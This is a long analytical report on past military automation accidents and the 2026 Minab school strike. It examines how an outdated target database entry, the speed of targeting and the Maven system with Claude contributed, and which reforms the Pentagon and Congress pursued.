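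That last arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The panel estimated that some 60 batteries could have made millions of sightings of friendly aircraft. If they made two million, an error rate of one in a million would still mark two friendly aircraft as targets. An extremely accurate classifier can still be dangerous when real targets are this rare, and the same applies to AI that searches a city for a few enemy vehicles.

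The Army first looked at the operators. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said in a briefing that crews had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The following year a general asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory to investigate the operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". The researchers concluded that the Army had taught operators this trust. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training consisted largely of rote drills and did not include this warning.

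The U.S. Army announced changes to hardware, software and tactics in 2004. Hawley describes a later software package and a proposed coordination centre, which would move firing decisions away from two people in a van. The Army also began to revise its training. But when it tested the new software in 2006, simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still far too common. Those who requested the software's release mostly ignored these problems.

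All of this was at level 1 or 2. The panel called for more operator control only for Patriot and its planned successor, though the recommendation could have become a principle for every automated weapon.

### USS *John S. McCain*

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker in the crowded Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The crew was steering through a computerised bridge system with touch-screen controls, though the ship's weapons were not involved.

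One sailor had been handling both steering and engine power. The captain ordered a second sailor to take over the power controls, and during the handover somebody accidentally transferred the steering too. The first sailor thought the steering had failed, but it was working throughout. The propellers were also turning at different speeds, which helped swing the ship to port. The crew was running the system in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against such transfers. Ding reports that the captain had got used to this mode partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions.

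The U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) attributed the John S McCain's collision mainly to complacency, over-confidence and a failure to follow procedure. It also acknowledged that the bridge crew had poor knowledge of the console and that even the captain lacked proper training for a steering failure. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers.

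Two years later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency, found among other things that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely, according to PassageMaker. But NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gave the probable cause as the Navy's weak oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures.

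The Navy had meanwhile asked its crews about the controls. Sailors overwhelmingly wanted physical throttles back, and the Navy planned to start installing them in the summer of 2020, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis called the existing controls "overly complex" and said no particular specification governed how shipbuilders designed a bridge.

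New throttles are a level 1 repair, and better training and procedures are level 2. The NTSB also asked the Navy to apply an industry standard for designing equipment around its users whenever it modernised complex systems. That recommendation applies to more than one console, but it still would not affect most military automation.

### How blame moves from the operator to the system

Investigators of all three accidents looked at the crew first, and later studies gave more weight to design. Ding thinks the usual theories of accidents encourage this order. Both Perrow's work on "normal" accidents and the Berkeley group's on high-reliability organisations concentrate on what happens once a system is in service. By then, engineers have made most of the decisions that affect safety, 70 to 90% of them according to one study of military aviation mishaps that Ding cites.

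He blames a way of buying software called the waterfall model. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and the operators try it out near the end. If they find the display confusing or use the system in a way nobody expected, the basic design is by then too expensive to change, so commanders have to train people to cope with it.

In the 1991 Gulf War, a known software fault caused a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia to fail to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The system counted time in tenths of a second, which its computer could store only approximately, so its timing error grew the longer it ran. After about 100 hours, the clock was off by a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre. Specialists had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would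 run the system for so long without restarting it.

Official investigations can easily miss causes like this. Ding notes that military operators usually staff the boards of inquiry and are reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials. Fogarty's 153-page report referred to the captain of the *Vincennes* more than 70 times and never mentioned RCA. After the *McCain* collision, the officials and companies responsible for the bridge system did not face consequences comparable to those the ship's officers faced, and the same contractor got the job of redesigning the controls.

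Ding's favourable example is the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force's own programmers had developed it with constant feedback from users, and they fixed it within 12 hours when the number of flights overloaded it. But this was one 17-day operation, and scheduling flights is very different from deciding whether to fire on an aircraft. His other cases are all American, and poor training played a part in each, so they do not prove that better procurement would have prevented the accidents.

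Still, officials will probably follow the same pattern after an AI accident, choosing many of the repairs while they see the problem as human error. Even if they later accept that the software was at fault, the obvious remedy is to change that software. Ding wants the Pentagon to reform how it develops all of its software, which would be close to level 3, but none of the three accidents led to that reform.

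### Two responses that went further

The Soviet destruction of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 had more effect on civilian life. On 1 September 1983 the airliner strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul, and a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Automation also played a part. International investigators concluded a decade later that the autopilot had held a constant compass heading instead of following the planned route, and that the crew had not noticed.

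Two weeks after the shootdown, the Reagan administration promised that civilian aircraft could use the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American military's satellite navigation network, for free once it was ready. The offer came quickly because most of the work was under way. The GPS design already included a civilian signal, and companies were building receivers for it. The full network was not operational until 1995, and the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. The shootdown probably did more to strengthen the commitment to civilian access than to create it.

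Wider access to GPS does not belong on the four-level scale, because it gave civilians a technology rather than regulating one. In May 1984, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, also adopted a treaty amendment against using weapons on civilian aircraft in flight. The amendment covers a whole category of military action, so it is comparable to level 3, but it did not take effect until 1998, ten years after the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655.

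The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 came from a long series of smaller scares. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at each other. An American destroyer scraped against two Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed just after flying low past an American aircraft carrier, killing the bomber's crew. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union agreed to them in 1970.

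The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, announce dangerous manoeuvres and stop simulating attacks. Naval officers from both sides met privately every year to review complaints. Repetition gave the two navies a practical reason to negotiate, because either might lose the next ship, although it can also make the public indifferent to accidents. The agreement limited the ships' behaviour but not the fleets themselves, so it was at level 2. It would be a useful model for the two navies with automated defences in the strait if they could write its rules into their software.

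### The Kabul strike and a reform that did not last

On 29 August 2021, near the end of the evacuation from Kabul, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. Officers thought the driver was preparing a bomb attack on the airport. The strike they ordered killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake after journalists investigated.

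The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication in the Kabul strike, but no violation of the laws of war. Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, is close to what Fogarty had called scenario fulfillment 33 years earlier. People chose the target in Kabul, but an AI system that labeled a target with high confidence could make the same bias worse.

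This time the Pentagon attempted a much wider reform, which ProPublica attributes to the Kabul strike and a New York Times investigation into earlier air strikes. But the preparation had started well before either. Just Security notes that a 2018 law had required a policy on civilian harm. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the reform also drew on nine studies published between 2013 and 2022. As in Kingdon's theory, specialists had most of a solution ready when the shocking event came.

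The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 had 11 objectives and 133 actions. It put specialists in military commands to help planners avoid harming civilians, and called for a central database of incidents. Congress required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and in December 2023 the Pentagon issued a permanent instruction on civilian harm. The plan covered almost every kind of operation, with or without AI. It belongs at level 2, but was unusually broad for that level.

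By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and made partial progress on the other four. The inspector general found that the Pentagon was behind schedule, partly because of slow hiring and weak oversight. The committee in charge had waited until December 2024 to decide which offices were mainly responsible for each action.

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, said he wanted a more lethal military and had little patience for restrictions on combat forces. In February, two senior officials proposed major changes to the plan. Hegseth announced no decision, but commands stopped hiring, lost specialists or moved them to other jobs. The committee stopped meeting, and the database, due to open that October, lost its funding.

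Current and former staff told ProPublica that the mission had shrunk by about 90%. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Center went from 40 people to nine during 2025, a cut of 78%, and that the team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from ten to one. Two officials said the nine people left at the Center could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

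The Center meanwhile developed an AI assistant to help military staff analyse the civilian surroundings of an operation. It reportedly cut assessment time by 97% in one Army exercise. A defence official said a related tool, which uses Maven, gives civilians a "better layer of protection". Such tools could help a well-staffed team review more targets, but if a command has only one specialist left, it is less clear who would notice the assistant's mistakes.

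The inspector general warned in May 2026 that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own policy, which federal law requires. A former Center official told The Intercept (2026) that even this report was a "whitewash". The under secretary for policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan, and ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in protest that summer.

The law had required a Center, but its leaders still cut it to nine people. Analysts described a familiar cycle to ProPublica, in which a disaster leads to promises and reviews, attention fades, and oversight slips until the next disaster. Reforms that depend on staff and habits may be particularly easy to undo, because an office can disappear through transfers and unfilled jobs, while taking the throttles out of a destroyer again would cost money.

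### Automation outside the armed forces

| Event | Deaths | Official explanation | Main response | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea, 1960s | A few, over several years | Dangerous manoeuvres by both navies | Agreement on conduct at sea, 1972 | 2 |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | 269 | Navigation error, then a Soviet attack | Promise of civilian GPS; treaty amendment | Off the scale; 3 |
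| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Stress and misread data | Recommended changes to displays and training | 1 and 2 |
| Patriot, 2003 | 3 | Poor identification, too much automation | Software, tactics and training | 1 and 2 |
| USS *John S. McCain*, 2017 | 10 | Crew errors, then Navy oversight and design | Physical throttles, training and procedures | 1 and 2 |
| Kabul strike, 2021 | 10 | Confirmation bias and poor communication | Civilian harm plan, later mostly dismantled | 2 |

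None of these accidents appears to have led to general rules for civilian automation. The *McCain* collision was the closest to civilian regulators' existing work, because merchant ships also have computerised bridges, but the NTSB addressed all seven of its recommendations to the Navy. In two of them, it asked the Navy to adopt civilian standards, namely the industry's design principles and the rest requirements for merchant sailors.

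After the *Vincennes* inquiry, the Navy paid for a long research programme on how teams make decisions under stress. The results helped shape later training for hospital staff, and hospitals could use them without any new law.

The best candidate for a level 3 response is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued nine years after the Patriot shootdowns. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, has since written about the shootdowns as a leading example of how automated weapons fail, and they may well have influenced the directive's concern with unintended engagements. But the Pentagon was also preparing for more capable autonomous weapons at the time, and the long gap makes it less likely that the shootdowns were the only cause.

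Legislators may have made no civilian rules partly because Aegis and Patriot had no civilian versions to regulate. Companies do, however, sell similar language models to armed forces, banks and schools. The Iran Air 655 accident of 1988 and the Patriot accidents of 2003 are therefore a better guide to the aftermath of a failure in purpose-built targeting software than to that of a failure in a model that millions of civilians also use.

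## The Minab school strike and the dispute over its cause

The Maven Smart System combines targeting software with Claude, a language model that the AI company Anthropic also sells to businesses and the public. Since American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, people have at different times blamed a military database, targeting software, and Claude, which some of them used at work. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late September, so most of the evidence about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

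### The strike and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The United States and Israel had started bombing Iran that morning, and teachers were phoning parents to come and collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties in war, quotes a teacher who was in the schoolyard when the first missile hit at around 11:16 a.m. She said a second followed less than a minute later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, puts the attack before 10:45 and reports three missiles. One of them hit the prayer room, where the principal had sent pupils to shelter. The missiles were probably Tomahawks, which the US Navy fires from ships and neither Iran nor Israel has.

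Early counts of the dead were higher than later ones. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* cited state media reports of at least 175 dead in all. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156. Since the 168 included everyone killed, some reports may have mistaken it for the number of children. Airwars looked for independent confirmation of each name.

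| Source of the count | When | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by CNN | March | At least 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, cited by The Washington Post | March | At least 175 | Not stated |
| Minab prosecutor | April | 156, including a foetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | October | At least 157 | 123 |

Boys had classes on the school's ground floor, and 73 of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were boys, though many news reports call it a girls' school.

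In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 senators told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a toll of 175 would make the Minab strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. Even the lowest count is about 15 times the toll of the 2021 Kabul strike, so a weak response to Minab could not be explained by the accident being too small.

### An old entry in the target database

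The school building used to belong to the naval base. Satellite images show a wall between the two from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to The Washington Post. The watchtowers were also removed, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school had been easy to find online for years. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that Reuters came across it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

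The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the Pentagon's database of potential targets, still listed the building as part of the base. Each entry in the database has an office responsible for keeping it up to date. For Minab, that office was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which ran the campaign. Central Command officers then used the old data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to the first press reports, which Human Rights Watch (2026) recounts. The accounts are not fully consistent, since one person told the Post that the building had been listed as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

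According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst spotted the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the GAO pointed out long-standing problems with the system, as it once had with NORAD's computers.

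Staff reviewed the site several more times after 2019 without correcting the entry. American doctrine also provides for "target vetting", an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command skipped this check.

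The most damaging claim about commanders came in July, when Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is right, the Pentagon's systems could already detect that the information was old, and people with the authority to stop the strike went ahead.

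Cohen's sources also said that DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence after a notable strike, but that by early July nobody had ordered them to do this for Minab. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have been done at the same time, and accused the Pentagon of "damage control".

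### What Maven did and did not do

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) explains that the name Maven covers both Palantir's platform and a set of image-recognition models from several contractors. The models scan pictures and video for people, vehicles and other objects.

Before the Iran war, planners used Maven to suggest targets, produce precise coordinates and rank the targets by importance, according to the Post's sources. It also helped match each target with a unit and a weapon, according to a Pentagon official cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Accounts of Claude's part differ. Albergotti's sources said it scanned and summarised documents for the platform, while The Decoder, relying on earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

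Neither account shows that Maven or Claude picked out the school. It was a fixed site that the United States had known about for years, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if it had not already been on a target list. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that people compiled the lists of fixed targets over decades. So Maven's most likely role was to carry an existing entry from a target list into the plan for the first day.

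Just Security suggests that an AI system in that role would not have created the error but still "may have laundered it" into the strike plan. An officer who sees an old entry on a modern screen, with exact coordinates and a priority ranking, may assume that a person or system has checked it recently.

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. This seems to conflict with the July reports of ignored warnings, which The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and Maven did not carry them over, or if different officers saw different screens. Whether warnings appeared, and who saw them, matters a lot for deciding whom to blame, and only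 the unpublished investigation could settle these questions.

Critics often cite 2024 Pentagon data, repeated by Air Force Times, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures have little bearing on the school strike, because they measure how well the software recognises objects in images, and nobody has reported that Maven mislabelled an image of the school as a barracks.

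The pace of the campaign is better documented. The first day's total of more than 1,000 targets averages one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, estimates that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026).

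However, 86 seconds was the interval between strikes, not the time available to check a target. Israel's armed forces said the two countries had spent thousands of hours preparing their lists. The pressure on American staff came from having to update a very large list shortly before the war, with hundreds of locations added in the last few weeks. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have been reviewed again.

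### From Claude to a list of causes

In the first days after the strike, many people suspected Claude. Reporters had already linked Claude to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic was in a public fight with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the armed forces use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The administration called this a "supply chain risk" and began replacing Claude, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. When Futurism asked whether AI had played any part in bombing the school, the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny it.

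A small American news site quoted a Pentagon programmer as saying that the department had connected a Claude-based system to many of its core operational decisions. Defense One (2026) replied that this description of Claude's role was not quite right, since Claude was one component of Maven.

On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported the military investigation's preliminary finding that the United States had hit the school, possibly because of outdated targeting data. Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. President Trump had blamed Iran two days earlier, suggesting that it might have its own Tomahawks.

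Over the next few weeks, several writers tried to clear AI of blame. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. He argued that AI would probably have caught the mistake because it can quickly compare old and new images and search the internet. That is plausible, but somebody would have had to request the comparison, and his sources did not know whether anyone had. He also wrote that the speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong", but anonymous sources less than three weeks after the strike were limited evidence for such a firm conclusion.

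The technology historian Kevin Baker argued in The Guardian that language models had nothing to do with the strike. A techyes article about Manson's book contrasts Baker's essay with the many early reports that focused on whether Claude had hallucinated, or made something up. Even if Claude was not at fault, Maven could still have been. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* gives a similar account, in which the fault lay in an old database entry that passed through very fast targeting software without enough human review.

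Suspicion of Claude persisted. In June an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added an entry titled *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026). The entry, which is partly AI-generated, says that nobody knew exactly how the military had used the model. Amnesty International USA noted that Anthropic's chief executive had told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the armed forces had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. As in the hypothetical case of the sunken ferry, the military holds the records that could connect an accident to a frontier model.

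By July many politicians were treating the strike as an intelligence failure. In their letter to Hegseth, the 25 senators asked about old data, unconnected databases, target vetting, staff and training, but did not mention AI.

In September, a Bloomberg investigation again named AI among the causes, drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the causes they gave as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. Maven had reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes. After deep cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection staff, no specialist in civilian harm had looked at the site before the strike.

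Erfan, who writes a partisan newsletter, turned Bloomberg's finding into a headline that blamed only AI. The Ukrainian magazine Focus covered the same investigation under the title *Провал разведки и технологий* ("a failure of intelligence and technology"; Калинин, 2026), which is closer to what Bloomberg found. "Overreliance" is also a criticism of the people who used the software, because Maven could have worked as designed while officers trusted it to do something it was never meant to do.

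Palantir took roughly this position. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said in March that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Trump conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike, but told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report".

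### Three readings and the reforms they suggest

| Reading | Main evidence | Reforms it suggests | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure | Maven did not flag the old entry, though some staff expected it to | Better checks inside Maven, or independent tests of all targeting AI; tests of frontier models if Claude was at fault | 1, 3 or 4 |
| Human and data failure | The 2019 correction never reached the target database, and later reviews missed the error | Connected databases, compulsory vetting and more analysts | 1 and 2 |
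| Failure of speed | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings in a rush to supply targets | Minimum checking times or limits on the number of targets, in one command or for all AI-assisted targeting | 2 or 3 |

People who call Minab an AI failure can mean that Claude invented the target or that it mishandled an existing one. The database entry was already wrong in 2019, and Anthropic did not release Claude until 2023, so Claude did not invent the target. If it had, legislators would have a strong reason to look at frontier models in general. Claude might still have moved the school up the target list or summarised its file badly, though no official has said so publicly.

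The complaint that Maven failed to flag the old entry has more support. Whether this failure was a malfunction depends on what Palantir had promised and what the military had told its staff. If officers wrongly believed that Maven checked the age of the intelligence, their position was similar to that of the Patriot crews of 2003, who had learned to trust their system without learning its weaknesses. Palantir later added such a check, which suggests that it was feasible, but not that the company had been responsible for it before the strike.

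The case for a human and data failure is the strongest, because nearly every account of the strike includes the outdated entry. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also attributes the Minab strike to faulty historical data. A similar failure happened without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after planners relied on an outdated map.

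This reading could easily lead to more use of AI. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the target database with public services like Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person for review. The idea is sensible and might have saved the school, but it would not help if commanders ignored the results, as they reportedly ignored the warnings they already had.

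It would also need people to look at what the software found. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, described targeting as a dying career that the armed forces had neglected during two decades of counterterrorism. He could barely find people for the job in 2017. He also told the Post that the biggest challenge is giving a model current and accurate data, and that catching mistakes is "what targeteers are paid to do".

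Explanations that blame speed involve both the software and the people using it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials in the same article said that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended, and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Witnesses made a related argument to Congress in September, saying that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

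If one database entry in 1,000 were as badly out of date as the one for Minab, a campaign against 100 targets would have about a 10% chance of including such a mistake, while a campaign against 13,000 would include about 13 unless somebody caught them first. The error rate is invented, but the example shows how faster targeting can kill more civilians even if the software makes no errors of its own. To prevent this, armed forces would have to improve their data or their checks as quickly as they increased the number of targets.

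This explanation doesn't account for analysts' failure to correct the Minab entry during years of peace. More time in February might have made no difference. The senators also pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so any rush was partly its own choice. But if Cohen's sources are right about the warnings, speed explains why commanders missed one of their last chances to catch the error.

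The three readings are compatible, and the reported findings of the Pentagon's review contain parts of each. The old entry seems to have been necessary for the strike, and haste probably helped it get past the checks. Maven made the haste possible, but it is still unknown how much officers relied on it when they approved this target. On this evidence, Minab justifies reforms at levels 1 and 2 and is a reasonable argument for rules on all AI-assisted targeting at level 3. It gives very little support to a law on frontier models, unless the classified records show that Claude did more than has been reported.

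### Maven in Somalia

Disputes about AI and civilian deaths can also begin years after a strike. On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of strikes from the first years of Project Maven. According to Manson's book, American forces introduced Maven's image-recognition models to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. The models in Somalia were for special forces at the Baledogle air base, and developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

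Once that date was public, Shabibi could compare it with the record of civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia. He found that harm had increased with the arrival of AI. He also found no evidence that Maven had reduced it, although supporters of AI targeting often say that it will protect civilians.

The timing cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon still keeps secret how many strikes used the software, so outsiders cannot compare strikes made with and without it. Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and more strikes under looser rules could have killed more civilians with or without AI. These changes could also hide a benefit if Maven prevented some deaths while the campaign as a whole became more dangerous.

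Shabibi's clearest example of AI contributing to a strike is from October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, who lost his right arm, said the three men in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

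At Minab the software apparently passed on an old human mistake, whereas at Barisha it drew a commander's attention to people he might otherwise have left alone. That makes Barisha the better example of AI contributing to civilian deaths, even though a person ordered the attack. But the public learned of Maven's part only from Manson's book in 2026, almost seven years later. Journalists covered the deaths in 2019, when legislators might have responded, but they had no way of knowing that AI had been involved.

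## What the Pentagon and Congress changed after Minab

In September 2026, details came out of the changes the Pentagon had made after the Minab strike, though it still had not published its investigation. Central Command had changed its targeting software and tightened some procedures. By then Congress was working on rules for military AI in general, but a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic had given legislators a separate reason to write them.

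### Repairs to Maven

After the strike, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven team to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These level 1 repairs let the software reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. At Minab, such a check might have compared the database entry for a military building with satellite images of a play area.

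The military also added more open-source intelligence (public information, such as maps and business listings) to show planners what civilians are doing near a target. Staff now follow stricter procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike, which is a level 2 reform. These procedures also address a reported weakness, since staff may not have reviewed older targets again before the war.

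Minab almost certainly caused these repairs. The organisations that ran the campaign and its software made them afterwards, and the repairs match the faults officials described.

Even after these changes, Maven cannot correct the military's master database. If the new software detects that a barracks has become a school, someone still has to change the entry. Nobody did that after an analyst spotted the school in 2019. The software could flag the same mistake in every campaign without anyone fixing it.

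Public descriptions of the new procedures also leave unclear whether a hurried commander could still bypass a warning, as commanders reportedly did before the strike. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or wrong intelligence could cause deadly mistakes.

### Why the remedy was more AI

The Pentagon's reported changes include stricter human reviews, but software does much of the new checking. The Pentagon could have relied mainly on people instead, by hiring more analysts, rebuilding the civilian protection teams it had cut, or limiting how many targets a command approves in a day.

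That choice is easy to defend. Comparing thousands of old entries with recent pictures is slow, dull work for people, but a computer can do it quickly. Skilled targeting staff are scarce, as Shanahan had found in 2017. A daily limit would also have given up the speed that made commanders want Maven.

The Pentagon's demand for Maven has grown since the strike. In March, soon after the strike, the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a permanent programme by the end of September. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by late September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who linked the growth to the Iran war (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days and called the results "magic on the battlefield".

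The Pentagon's break with Anthropic did not take language models out of targeting either. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief, filed in June in a lawsuit against the AI company xAI. The AI chief said that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

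Growth on this scale can cancel out the benefit of a repair. Suppose again that one database entry in 1,000 is as badly out of date as the one for Minab, so a campaign against 13,000 targets includes 13 such entries. If human reviewers catch half, six or seven get through. If the improved software catches 70% of the bad entries, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only a tenth of the rest, three or four get through. But if the faster process also doubles the number of targets, about seven get through, slightly more than before the repair. These figures are invented, but they show why checking each target more reliably may not reduce the number of mistaken strikes.

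The offices that supervise military AI have not grown with it. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on the little-known website Bureaucracy Times, describes a GAO audit that found the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70% understaffed. Nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and its main coordinating council had gone months without meeting.

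### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026), he used it to order the armed forces and security agencies to adopt the technology faster. He also gave Defense Secretary Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and told him to review it every year.

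A rewrite of the directive would be a level 3 response because it would apply to autonomous weapons in general. But level 3 rules can be looser than the ones they replace. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) quotes the memorandum as directing the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while "maintaining rigorous oversight". The memorandum did not specify who would provide that oversight. In mid-June Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that the update would increase the risk to civilians, and asked how it would keep autonomous weapons from harming Americans.

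The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had been published by early December. Legislators might learn of one first, because a law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Until a text is published, nobody outside the government can tell whether the rewrite will add safeguards or remove them.

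Hegseth's other plans suggest that he wants far more autonomous weapons. On 30 September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The memo calls for sending the president a nominee for commander by 7 January and starting operations by October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. The memo says that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

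So the Pentagon can keep expanding its use of autonomous weapons even if Congress passes nothing, while new legal limits on those weapons would require Congress to pass a law.

### The military AI bills

In May and June, six Democratic senators introduced five bills on military AI, and one of the senators, Mark Kelly, introduced a sixth with the Republican Tom Cotton. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced a seventh, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. All seven are at level 3, but they differ a lot in how much they could have done about a strike like the one on Minab.

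| Main sponsors | Main requirements | Likely effect in a case like Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Reviews and realistic tests; categories based on how much human judgement a system needs | Small, because the tests would examine the software and not the age of the data |
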